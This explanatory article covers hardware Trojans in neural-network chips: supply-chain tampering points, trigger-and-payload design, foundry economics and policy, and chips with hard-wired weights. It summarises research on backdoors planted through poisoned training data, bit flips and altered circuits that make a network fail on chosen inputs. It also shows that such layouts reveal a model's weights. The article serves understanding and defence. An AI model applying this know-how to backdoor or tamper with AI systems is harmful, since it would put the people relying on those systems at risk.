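# Tampering with neural-network chips during manufacture: outsourced fabrication, hard-wired weights and hardware Trojans

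## What is a neural-network chip, and who handles it before it ships?

A neural-network chip is an integrated circuit that runs a trained neural network. It takes in data, such as an image from a car's camera, and produces an answer, such as "stop sign". The company that designs the chip usually sends a geometric drawing of the circuit to a foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others. Other companies make the masks used to print the circuit onto silicon, test the finished chips and seal them in packages.

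Several of these parties could alter the circuit before the buyer receives it. Engineers call a malicious alteration a hardware Trojan. In a neural-network chip, a Trojan can make the network fail on inputs the attacker chooses without changing its other answers. Clements and Lao worked out one of the first such attacks in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

### What the chip computes

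A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a simple function, called the activation function, and the result is the neuron's activation. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the network learns in training.

ReLU, a widely used activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3 and has the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.6. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −0.4 and the neuron would output 0.

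A whole layer does this for all its neurons at once:

H_l = f(W_l · H_{l−1})

Here H_{l−1} is the list of activations from the previous layer, W_l is the table of weights for layer l, and f is the activation function. The first layer works on the input itself. In a network that sorts images into categories, the last layer has one neuron for each category, and the network's answer is the category whose neuron has the highest value. The network that Clements and Lao used for handwritten digits has seven layers, with 15,680 neurons in the first and 10 in the last.

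During training, software adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers. The weights then stay fixed while the network is in use, a phase called inference.

Software usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Circuits that handle such numbers are large and use a lot of power, so chip designers often quantize the network, which means rounding each weight to one of a small set of values that fits in fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and needs a quarter of the storage. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes quantization as common in accelerators, the chips or parts of chips built to run neural networks quickly and with little power.

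### GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a general-purpose chip with many small arithmetic units, and its owner can load almost any network onto it. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory without a specific job, and its user configures the circuit later by loading a file. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) does one job, and nobody can rearrange its circuit after manufacture, but it can be faster and use less power. *HAMLOCK* (2025), a study of attacks on small connected devices, attributes these devices' need for custom ASICs to tight limits on chip area and power.

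How much the manufacturer learns about the network depends on the type of chip. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) explains that a vendor makes the FPGA and hardware designers supply the circuit that runs on it, so the factory need not see that circuit. The maker of a GPU or a general accelerator sees the circuit but not the network that will run on it. Warnecke and colleagues point out that Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine are made independently of the models they later run, and that the trained model often does not exist yet when the accelerator is built.

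An ASIC with hard-wired weights contains them in its circuit or wiring from the start, so whoever manufactures it receives the network along with the design.

### From trained model to shipped chip

Suppose a fabless company, which designs chips but owns no factory, has trained a network to read traffic signs and wants to build it into an ASIC with hard-wired weights.

The design house's engineers quantize the weights and describe the circuit in a specialised language such as Verilog. At this point the design house holds the training data, the weights and the plan of the chip, and a dishonest employee could change any of them.

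The engineers buy some parts of the design as ready-made circuit blocks, which the industry calls IP cores. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* describes them as modular components for reuse in many designs. Sometimes the block is the accelerator itself, according to Warnecke and colleagues. The supplier of a block could hide extra logic in it. Outside contractors who add structures that make the chip easier to test could also insert a Trojan at this stage, according to Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues (2022) in *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management*.

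Software then turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) compares this step to compiling a computer program. More software places the gates on a grid and routes the wires. The vendor of these design tools can interfere with a chip without seeing it, because its programs process every version of the circuit on the customer's computers.

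*Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines what compromised tools could do at each step. A tool that generates the circuit could insert hidden logic, and a compromised checking tool could fail to report it. A tool that adds test structures could leave a concealed access port. The paper lists 717 possible attacks and rates 60 as highly feasible. These figures count combinations in a classification scheme and don't measure how often such attacks happen, but the researchers carried out three of the attacks on a design flow made up of open-source tools.

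The design work ends with a layout file, usually in the GDSII format. It gives the exact shapes on every layer of the chip, with transistors in the lower layers and metal wiring in the upper ones. Engineers check the file against the timing, power and manufacturing rules, then send it to the foundry.

The transfer of the layout file to the foundry is a weak point. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists among the possible attackers someone who intercepts the file, someone who breaks into the foundry's submission portal, and a single foundry employee with access to intermediate files. An attacker can add working gates to the finished layout by replacing its filler cells. Placement software puts these cells in the gaps it has to leave between gates so that the wires can get through.

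Before manufacture can begin, the layout must be turned into photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer. The shapes on a modern chip are smaller than the wavelength of light would ordinarily allow a machine to print, so technicians add corrections to the layout. They also break complicated shapes into simple polygons, and the file often grows to several times its original size. A mask shop, typically a separate firm from the foundry, then makes the masks, which can cost millions of dollars.

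Al Shaikh and colleagues identify the preparation of this mask data as the step where a foundry would add working logic, because extra gates need extra shapes on the masks. The mask shop could also alter the shapes, though it receives only polygons, with no explanation of what the circuit does.

At the foundry, machines coat a silicon wafer, print a pattern on it, etch it and implant chemical impurities that control how the silicon conducts. They repeat these steps layer by layer. The foundry has the complete layout and controls the process, so it can also damage a chip without adding any logic. Changing the dose of impurities or the thickness of an insulating layer can make transistors wear out early.

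A foundry can also tamper with only some of the chips it makes. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to put a Trojan into a small part of a batch of bank-card chips. The separate mask adds cost, but a buyer who inspects only a few chips may pick clean ones.

The wafer now carries many copies of the chip. A testing machine touches each copy with fine probes, applies test patterns and looks for manufacturing faults: wires stuck at 0 or 1, open or shorted transistors, voltages out of range and signals that arrive late. Testers cannot add circuitry, but a dishonest tester could pass chips that should fail. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) call testing a security-critical stage for this reason in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST.

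A packaging firm cuts up the wafer, attaches metal contacts to the good chips and encloses them. Rekhi and colleagues say an attacker can insert a Trojan only before packaging, but *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* lists packaging among the stages at risk.

The NIST view is easier to defend for a single piece of silicon, because a packager cannot change the layout of finished transistors, though it could still substitute another chip. Newer products also combine several small chips, or chiplets, on a shared base called an interposer, and *ChipletQuake* (2025) treats tampering with the interposer as a separate risk. A firm that assembles such a product has more ways to tamper with it than a firm that packages a single chip.

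After stress tests, someone loads any data the chip needs, such as cryptographic keys, and the chip ships. *T-TER* (2019), a study of layout defences, calls what the foundry returns "a literal black box". The designer cannot easily see whether the circuit inside matches the design.

### Triggers and payloads

A hardware Trojan normally has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the Trojan, together with the circuitry that detects that condition. The payload is what the Trojan then does. In a minimal example from *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), the Trojan monitors two wires and flips the value on a third when the first two both carry a 1. Other triggers count events and activate the Trojan only after a long sequence.

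Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, had a test chip manufactured with four encryption circuits, each containing a Trojan unrelated to neural networks. The trigger was the signal that an encryption job had finished. The payload was a small oscillating circuit whose power use varied with the bits of the secret key, so anyone who measured the chip's power supply could read the key.

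The researchers assumed an attacker who works at the foundry, has only the finished layout and does not understand the whole design. Inserting the Trojan took a little over an hour, and it worked on every sample they tested. They played both victim and attacker, so the result shows that the attack is feasible in real silicon but is not evidence that anyone has done it to a customer.

This chip would pass an ordinary functional test, which applies inputs and checks the outputs against the expected ones. Its encryption results were always correct, and it leaked the key through its power supply.

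A Trojan that changes a chip's outputs usually hides behind a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular pattern on 64 wires, a tester trying a billion random patterns a second would need almost 600 years on average to hit it. Test engineers also choose patterns to expose faults in the intended circuit, but they don't write tests for circuits they don't know are there. Trippel and colleagues therefore expect functional testing to catch Trojans with simple triggers and miss those that need dozens of rare events. A buyer who checks a neural-network chip with ten thousand ordinary images has the same problem if the attacker has chosen an image outside that set.

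The need for a well-hidden trigger also affects which party is most dangerous. Rekhi and colleagues give a group made up of a malicious designer, integrator and manufacturer a threat level of 10 out of 10. Without the manufacturer the level falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to squeeze extra hardware into a finished layout, which makes the hardware easier to find. The levels rank the threats and were not measured.

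Trippel and colleagues assume the opposite, that only the foundry is untrustworthy, and cite a 2005 US government finding that the foundry was the most significant weakness in the supply chain. Hard-wired weights weaken the case for ranking the designer so far ahead of the foundry. A foundry that can recover the weights can calculate how the network will respond to any input, which gives it much of the knowledge needed to choose a trigger.

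### Poisoned data, edited files and flipped bits

An attacker can corrupt a neural network in easier ways than altering its chip, such as poisoning its training data. For instance, they can add pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them and label them as a different sign. The network then learns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the sticker is present. The backdoor is in the weights, so it is present on any hardware that runs the network.

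An attacker with access to the model file can skip the training and change the weights directly. Comparing the file with a clean copy will show the change.

An attacker can also leave the file alone and change the weights by flipping bits in the memory of a device already in use. Researchers have done this with lasers and with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing nearby ones. As of 2023, Warnecke and colleagues considered Rowhammer unreliable in practice, citing work in which a single flip could take days and other work showing that attacking a modern quantized network takes several flips.

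Before 2018, researchers divided attacks on neural networks into those on training, such as poisoning, and those on inference, such as bit flips. Clements and Lao added a production phase between the two, for attacks on the hardware. In their scenario, the attacker is in the supply chain and knows the network's structure and weights, but does not have the training data or the buyer's test data.

A manufacturer could change a chip's hard-wired weights, and Clements and Lao expected the effect to resemble that of editing the weights in a model file. They concentrated instead on changes to the circuits that carry out the neurons' calculations. With such a change, the training data are clean and the weights are correct, but some neurons no longer compute f(W_l · H_{l−1}) for the attacker's chosen input. A checksum of the model file would still match, and a software update cannot remove the extra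 circuit.

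## Why do companies have their chips made abroad?

An attack during manufacture is possible because one company usually designs a chip and another makes it. Fabless companies, which design chips but don't make them, earned 47% of the world's chip revenue in 2025, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. A few large firms, such as Intel and Samsung, still do both, and also make chips for other companies. Most other designers hire a foundry, because few of them sell enough chips to pay for a modern factory. The most advanced foundries developed mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, so designers in the United States and Europe that outsource have usually had their chips made abroad.

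### The price of a factory

The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process by a length in nanometres, such as 28nm or 3nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. The labels once tracked the size of features on the chip, but below about 16nm the steps between generations no longer match simple reductions in size, as the OECD's *The chip landscape* explains.

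Newer processes need more expensive factories. SemiMedia (2023) reported estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies that a factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $20 billion for 3nm chips and about $28 billion for 2nm chips. Yole Group's 2026 figure for a new leading-edge factory is over $30 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* attributes much of the increase to additional machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

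Suppose a company sells a million AI chips a year and builds its own 2nm factory for $28 billion. Assume that each wafer yields 100 good chips and that the factory stays competitive for five years. The company sells 5 million chips over those five years, so the factory adds $5,600 to the cost of each one. The company needs only 10,000 wafers a year from a factory that can process 600,000, so more than 98% of the capacity goes unused.

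If a foundry owns the same factory and fills it with orders from many customers, it makes 300 million chips of this size in five years, and the factory costs about $93 per chip. The designer pays that share as part of the price of a wafer, which IBS estimated at $30,000 for 2nm, or $300 for each good chip in this example. The price also covers materials, wages, electricity and the foundry's profit.

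If the company built a smaller factory, the cost would not fall in proportion, because even a small factory needs nearly the full range of machines. Manufacturers have instead been building larger factories, which the OECD attributes to economies of scale. It finds that the average factory for advanced logic chips (which do computation, unlike memory chips) has about one and a half times the capacity of the average factory for older logic chips.

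### The price of a design

Companies that share a factory must still pay the costs specific to each design, such as its set of photomasks. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, a set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes between 90nm and 45nm, over $1 million at 28nm and over $10 million at 7nm, and the price is approaching $40 million at 3nm.

The design work costs far more than the masks. IBS estimates that designing a fairly large 2nm chip costs $725 million, according to *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* in Tom's Hardware. Software accounts for about $314 million of that, and verification (checking that the circuit does what its designers intended) for about $154 million.

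*Mozart* (2025), a study of custom accelerators, uses a simple formula for the effect of such one-time costs:

C_unit = C_RE + C_NRE / V

C_unit is the total cost of one chip, C_RE is the cost of manufacturing it, C_NRE is the company's total one-time spending before production starts, and V is the number of chips it makes.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes chips with a language model's weights wired in, estimates costs for the older 28nm process. The smaller of its two chips costs about $64 to manufacture, package and test, and a mask set costs $2–3 million. At 10,000 chips, the masks add $250 to each one, for a total of $314. At a million chips, they add $2.50, for a total of about $66. These estimates include no one-time costs other than the masks and assume that 75% of the chips on a wafer work, a rate the paper describes as optimistic.

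At 2nm, design alone would cost $72,500 a chip for 10,000 chips and $725 a chip for a million, by IBS's estimate. Companies that sell tens of millions of phones or very expensive data-centre processors can recover that cost. A company that makes a modest number of sensors or cameras with a built-in neural network will normally choose an older process, in which a different group of countries leads.

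### Who makes the chips, and where

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips only for other companies, took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). Samsung's foundry business had 6.4% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had about 5%. TSMC's share was 65% in the second quarter of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*.

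TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint's 73% for the same quarter. In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis by the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) expects a share of only 44% for the year, but IDC's market also includes the output of companies that make their own chips.

TSMC makes most well-known AI chips. Counterpoint Research links demand for TSMC's 4nm process to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Zeng names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the customers driving demand for advanced processes. Broadcom helps other companies, including Google with its TPUs, turn their designs into finished chips. Apple is another large TSMC customer. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that processes of 7nm and below brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

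There are alternatives to TSMC. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in 2025 for chips from a factory in Texas. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on SMIC for its Ascend AI chips. Intel and Samsung both had their own 2nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung still has trouble getting enough working chips from each 2nm wafer, which Counterpoint considers the main obstacle to winning more orders.

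Designers have little choice of supplier while capacity is short. TrendForce reports that customers had fully booked TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines in the second quarter of 2026. The shortage is specific to advanced chips, since Yole Group estimates that foundries as a whole used only 73% of their capacity in 2025. Customers competing for these advanced lines probably have little leverage to demand extra security checks.

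The OECD counts chipmaking capacity by where the factories are, which a company's market share does not show. It measures capacity in wafers a month, converting all wafer sizes to 200mm equivalents. In September 2025 Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month for logic chips below 20nm, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million.

These figures make the United States look less dependent than it is. The OECD notes that more than half of US chipmaking capacity is in factories that serve only their owners, and that this will still be true after the planned expansions. Most of the world's foundry capacity, which any designer can hire, is in Taiwan and China. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports an earlier TrendForce estimate that Taiwan had 68% of capacity at 16nm and below and the United States 12%. The two sets of figures probably differ largely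 because they count Intel's factories differently.

China has the most capacity for making logic chips at 20nm and above, a range that includes the 28nm chips a designer might pick to save on masks. It can process 4.23 million wafers a month, followed by Taiwan with 2.48 million and Japan with 1.24 million. The OECD warns that these figures are rough, because many older factories can make several types of chip and their full capacity is counted towards each type. Some foreign designers already have chips made in China, and Counterpoint attributes part of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC's record revenue to overseas orders.

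### What the designer gives up

The layout a designer sends to the foundry usually consists of standard logic cells from a library made for the foundry's process, so the foundry's engineers can recognise the individual gates. They may not know what the whole circuit is for, but they have everything they need to reproduce it.

The designer gets much less information in return and has no independent record of what happened to the file, the masks or the wafers. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the files could swap a few logic cells for others from the same library without anyone else at the foundry cooperating or even knowing. Normal production would then carry the change into the finished chips.

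Looking inside a finished chip is possible but expensive. Technicians can photograph its fine structure with an electron microscope, but they have to grind or etch the chip first, which usually destroys it. They can therefore check only a sample, not the chips that go into products. Methods that leave the chip intact either show too little detail or, according to Dorschel and colleagues, need X-rays from a particle accelerator.

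### Tampering, interruption and theft

Relying on a foreign foundry creates three separate risks, and a measure against one may do nothing about the others. People often treat them as one risk in political debate.

A war, an earthquake, a blockade or an export ban could interrupt supply, leaving buyers with too few chips, though the ones that arrived would be sound. This risk depends on where the factories are and how many alternatives exist, so building more factories in more places reduces it.

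Someone at the foundry could also steal the design by copying the layout, selling it to a competitor or making extra chips to sell privately. The customer's own chips would still work normally. If the design contains hard-wired weights, the thief gets the trained network as well.

With tampering, the chips arrive on time and pass their tests, but some or all of them contain a circuit the customer did not order. A second supplier offers only limited help. A buyer could compare chips from two foundries, but would have to pay for a separate layout and mask set for each, and the chips would differ physically even if neither foundry had tampered with them.

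US policy in 2026 is mostly about supply. In January, President Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), which states that the US consumes about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires. It warns that a disruption of foreign supply would strain industry and the military, but its reasoning does not mention altered chips.

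The proclamation put a 25% tariff on certain advanced computing chips but exempted chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. These exemptions leave most American buyers of AI chips with little reason to change foundry. The Commerce Secretary also recommended a second phase of broader tariffs after trade negotiations, with relief for companies that invest in US production.

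### The Trusted Foundry programme

The US military took up the problem of tampering much earlier. In 2004 the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency started the Trusted Foundry programme and contracted with IBM, which then ran some of the most advanced chip factories in the country. The contract guaranteed the government access to these factories under special security rules. The department later accredited other companies, including mask makers, packagers and testers.

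The programme depended on IBM's commercial business because military orders make up a very small part of the chip market, far too little to pay for a new generation of factories every few years. IBM's own sales could not pay for them indefinitely either. In 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories.

GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7nm process in 2018 because it didn't expect enough customers to justify the cost. The military could then buy older chips from an accredited foundry or newer ones from a commercial foundry without the same controls. Like the million-chip company, a government that wants its own secure leading-edge factory would have trouble filling it with orders.

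The Department of Defense still accredits trusted suppliers, but it has also looked for ways to use commercial factories. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a project to make advanced chips for the military in Intel's American factories. Intel can spread the cost of those factories over its own processors, much as IBM once did, but as with IBM, the arrangement is at risk if the company's commercial business falters.

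### New factories in the United States and Europe

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to expand chip manufacturing and packaging in the United States. TSMC received an award of up to $6.6 billion for its site in Arizona, where the first factory began making 4nm chips in late 2024. In March 2025 the company raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. In August 2025 the US government converted most of Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in Intel.

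These projects will change where advanced chips are made, but they won't end the dependence on Taiwan. According to the OECD, factories planned or under construction in September 2025 would add 0.62 million wafers a month of advanced logic capacity in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan. If companies build all of them, the United States will have 1.46 million and Taiwan 2.02 million. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce expects the US share of advanced capacity to reach about 28% by 2030. The older forecast in van Gerven's article was 17% by 2027, with TSMC and Samsung owning more than half of that US capacity.

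Older processes have received less of this investment. The OECD found no planned US capacity for logic chips at 20nm and above, while companies in China planned to add 810,000 wafers a month. The maker of a cheap device with a small built-in network may therefore find it no easier to manufacture at home in 2030 than today.

The European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, aims to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors judged in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach that target and cited a forecast of 11.7%. Intel cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg, the largest of the new projects, in July 2025. TSMC and three European partners are building a factory in Dresden, but it will use processes between 28nm and 12nm, which are several generations behind the leading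 edge.

### Does manufacture at home remove the risk?

A domestic factory does help against tampering. The government can vet the staff, inspect the site and prosecute offenders, and a foreign state has fewer ways to pressure the management. Clements and Lao raise the possibility of a government forcing a foundry to alter chips meant for overseas customers. But this scenario applies to any country with a chip industry. For example, a factory in Arizona is domestic for an American buyer but foreign for a buyer in Germany or India.

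An employee with the access and knowledge to swap cells in a layout could work in Arizona as easily as in Taiwan. Background checks reduce the risk from employees, but they do not stop an outsider who breaks into the foundry's file storage.

According to the OECD, Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC, Intel and Samsung account for more than 90% of planned US chipmaking capacity of all types. Two of these companies, TSMC and Samsung, have their headquarters and much of their engineering abroad. People outside American supervision may therefore handle the design of a chip made in the United States, though this is not evidence of bad intent.

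A domestic foundry may also print from masks made in another country. Masks for the newest processes are hard to develop, and few companies can make them. Japan's Toppan Photomask is developing 2nm masks with IBM in a project that will support Rapidus's new factory in Japan, according to eeNews Europe's *IBM teams for 2nm, 1nm EUV mask development*. A buyer who wants a fully domestic chip has to ask where the masks are made as well as where the chip is made.

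Packaging has been the most visible gap in US chip production. In October 2025, when Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. Packagers can also tamper with chips, so sending the wafers abroad brings back part of the risk that domestic manufacture was meant to remove. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona that it expects to open in 2028.

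Making chips domestically doesn't prevent tampering with the design before it reaches the factory. A design house in California may license circuit blocks from suppliers in several countries and send test work to contractors in others. If one of those blocks contains a Trojan, even an honest domestic foundry will build it into the chip. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house, so their study doesn't cover such attacks. A policy aimed only at foundries rests on the same assumption.

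## Why wire the weights into the chip, and what does the manufacturer then learn?

Designers consider hard-wiring the weights because a chip that runs a large network can spend far more time and energy fetching weights from memory than calculating with them, and hard-wired weights don't have to be fetched. A designer who hard-wires the weights gives the foundry the trained network along with the layout.

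### The cost of fetching weights

The problem is clearest in large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these models use every weight to produce each token. The weights do not fit on the processor, so they are stored in separate memory chips, and the processor reads all of them again for each new token.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* works out the energy for a model with 7 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits. Reading one bit from the type of memory in phones and laptops takes about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the reading alone costs

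112 billion × 20 pJ = 2.24 J per token

A better arithmetic circuit does nothing to reduce this figure.

Reading also takes time. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so it needs about 4.2 milliseconds to read the 14 gigabytes. Its arithmetic units could do one token's calculations in about 0.014 milliseconds. If the GPU serves only one user, these units are idle more than 99% of the time.

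Data-centre operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token, so 64 users need one read instead of 64. A robot or a laptop usually has only one user, so it cannot share reads in this way.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that hard-wiring cuts the energy used for each weight from 201 picojoules on a GPU to about 4, a 50-fold saving. But 160 of the 201 picojoules go to fetching an 8-bit weight from memory for a single multiplication. The comparison therefore suits a device with one user better than a busy data centre, which can fetch a weight once and use it for many users. The estimated saving also falls to between 10-fold and 15-fold once the paper includes the ordinary processor that has to work alongside the chip.

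Networks that process images often apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so the chip can use each weight many times after fetching it once. In a camera or sensor, the smaller arithmetic circuits described below may therefore be a stronger reason for hard-wiring than the reduction in memory traffic.

Groq and Cerebras have tried to solve the problem without fixing the weights. They load the weights into SRAM, which is fast memory on the processor chip itself. SRAM takes up a lot of space, and the Cerebras chip covers most of a silicon wafer. Reading from SRAM also typically uses several times as much energy as the arithmetic, according to *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). But the owner can later load a different model onto the same chip.

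### Multiplying by a constant

A general-purpose multiplier has to work for any two numbers. If one of the numbers is always 0.375, a much simpler circuit will do.

A weight of 0.375 is 1/4 + 1/8. Dividing a binary number by 4 or 8 means moving its digits two or three places to the right, which a designer can do by connecting the wires to different positions. Multiplying by 0.375 then needs only one adder. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* counts 16 logic gates for this circuit and about 250 for a general multiplier. A weight of zero needs no circuit at all, and the paper estimates that 15–25% of weights will become zero after rounding.

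The drawback is that every weight needs its own circuit, whereas an ordinary chip reuses the same multiplier for millions of weights. FPGA tests in the same paper show a saving for a single neuron and the drawback for a whole network. For one neuron with 64 inputs, hard-wiring reduced the logic blocks needed from 1,425 to 788. For a small complete network with 16,384 weights, the version with stored weights needed 11,309 blocks and the hard-wired version needed 170,502, over three times as many as the FPGA has.

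These numbers cast doubt on the paper's estimates for full-size chips. By the paper's count, each hard-wired weight and its adder need 243 gates. But its smaller chip would hold 1.1 billion weights in 520 square millimetres, which leaves about half a square micrometre per weight, roughly the area of a single gate in a 28nm process. A chip with a separate multiplier for every weight would have to be more than a hundred times larger, so the paper's manufacturing estimate of $64 is far too low for that design. The chip could come closer to 520 square millimetres only by storing the weights in a denser form and sharing the arithmetic circuits.

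Liu and colleagues did a similar calculation for gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI language model with about 120 billion weights. Even in a 5nm process, a separate constant multiplier for each weight would cover about 176,000 square millimetres. Printing machines can expose only a small part of that area at a time, and each part would need a different pattern because its weights would be different. The designer would need more than 200 sets of photomasks, costing over $6 billion.

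### Read-only memory beside the arithmetic

Read-only memory (ROM) is a denser way to fix the weights. It stores each bit as the presence or absence of a connection or transistor, which the foundry sets when it makes the chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* assumes that a bit of ROM takes less than half the area of a bit of SRAM in a 28nm process. The designer can place the memory beside the arithmetic circuits, so the weights travel only a short distance.

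BitROM, a 2025 design for small devices, applies this approach to language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by such a weight means subtracting the input, ignoring it or adding it. The design stores two weights in each transistor, and its developers evaluated it for the old 65nm process.

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, has gone further and put a hard-wired language model into service. Its HC1 chip contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. TSMC makes the chip on its 6nm process, and only a few of the chip's layers change from one model to the next. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says the chip combines storage and computation at about the density of ordinary memory chips, but he does not explain the circuit. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, he says Taalas can turn a model it has not seen before into hardware in two months.

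According to the company, the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest competitor. A conventional chip would struggle to match this, however fast its arithmetic. Even at 3 bits per weight, it would have to read 51 terabytes of weights a second to serve one user, about 15 times what an H100's memory can deliver.

Taalas gave up some quality for this speed. The HC1 stores its weights with 3 or 6 bits each, and Bajic acknowledges that the model performs somewhat worse than it does on a GPU. The company's second-generation chips use a standard 4-bit format, which is meant to reduce the loss.

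AMD, one of the largest designers of AI chips, agreed to buy the company in August 2026. AMD (2026) said it would add the technology to its plans for future accelerators and develop systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for iNews24 that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met.

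The title of SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) suggests that AMD bought Taalas to make a range of hard-wired products, but the purchase does not guarantee them. AMD's announcement names no models and does not say whether customers will be able to supply their own.

### Weights as wires

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, propose wiring the weights into the chip. Their method relies on quantized weights having few possible values, only 16 for a 4-bit weight.

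Each neuron has a separate region for each of these values. If an input has a weight of 2, the designer runs its wire to the region for 2. That region adds up its inputs and then multiplies the total by 2. This gives the same answer as multiplying each input separately, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

**Example – a neuron with six inputs**

Suppose a neuron's weights can only be −1, 0.5, 1 or 2. Its six inputs, x1 to x6, are 3, 1, 4, 2, 1 and 2. The designer has connected them as follows.

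| Region | Wires that end there | Sum of inputs | Sum × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | x2, x6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | −3 |
| 0.5 | x3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | x5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x1, x4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 10 |

The weighted sum is −3 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 10. The neuron needs four multiplications instead of six.

Somebody who has the layout can work out the weights without ever seeing the model file. The wire from x1 ends in the region for 2, so the first weight is 2. The second wire ends in the region for −1, so the second weight is −1. Following all six wires gives the weights: 2, −1, 0.5, 2, 1, −1.

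In gpt-oss 120B, a typical neuron has 2,880 inputs, so the method replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16. The additions also become simpler, because the chip sends in each input one binary digit at a time and a region only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1.

The complete design uses 16 chips of about 827 square millimetres each, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. The weights are in four of the upper metal layers, M8 to M11. Everything below these layers is the same on all 16 chips, so the chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including the most expensive ones. Sharing them reduces the estimated cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million. With design work, wafers, testing and other one-time expenses, the estimated total is $184 million.

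The researchers have not had the chip made. They wrote a description of the circuit, used commercial design software to produce a layout, and simulated its speed and power use. The layout passed the usual checks of its geometry and wiring, which is good evidence that the wires would fit, but these checks do not show how many chips on each wafer would work.

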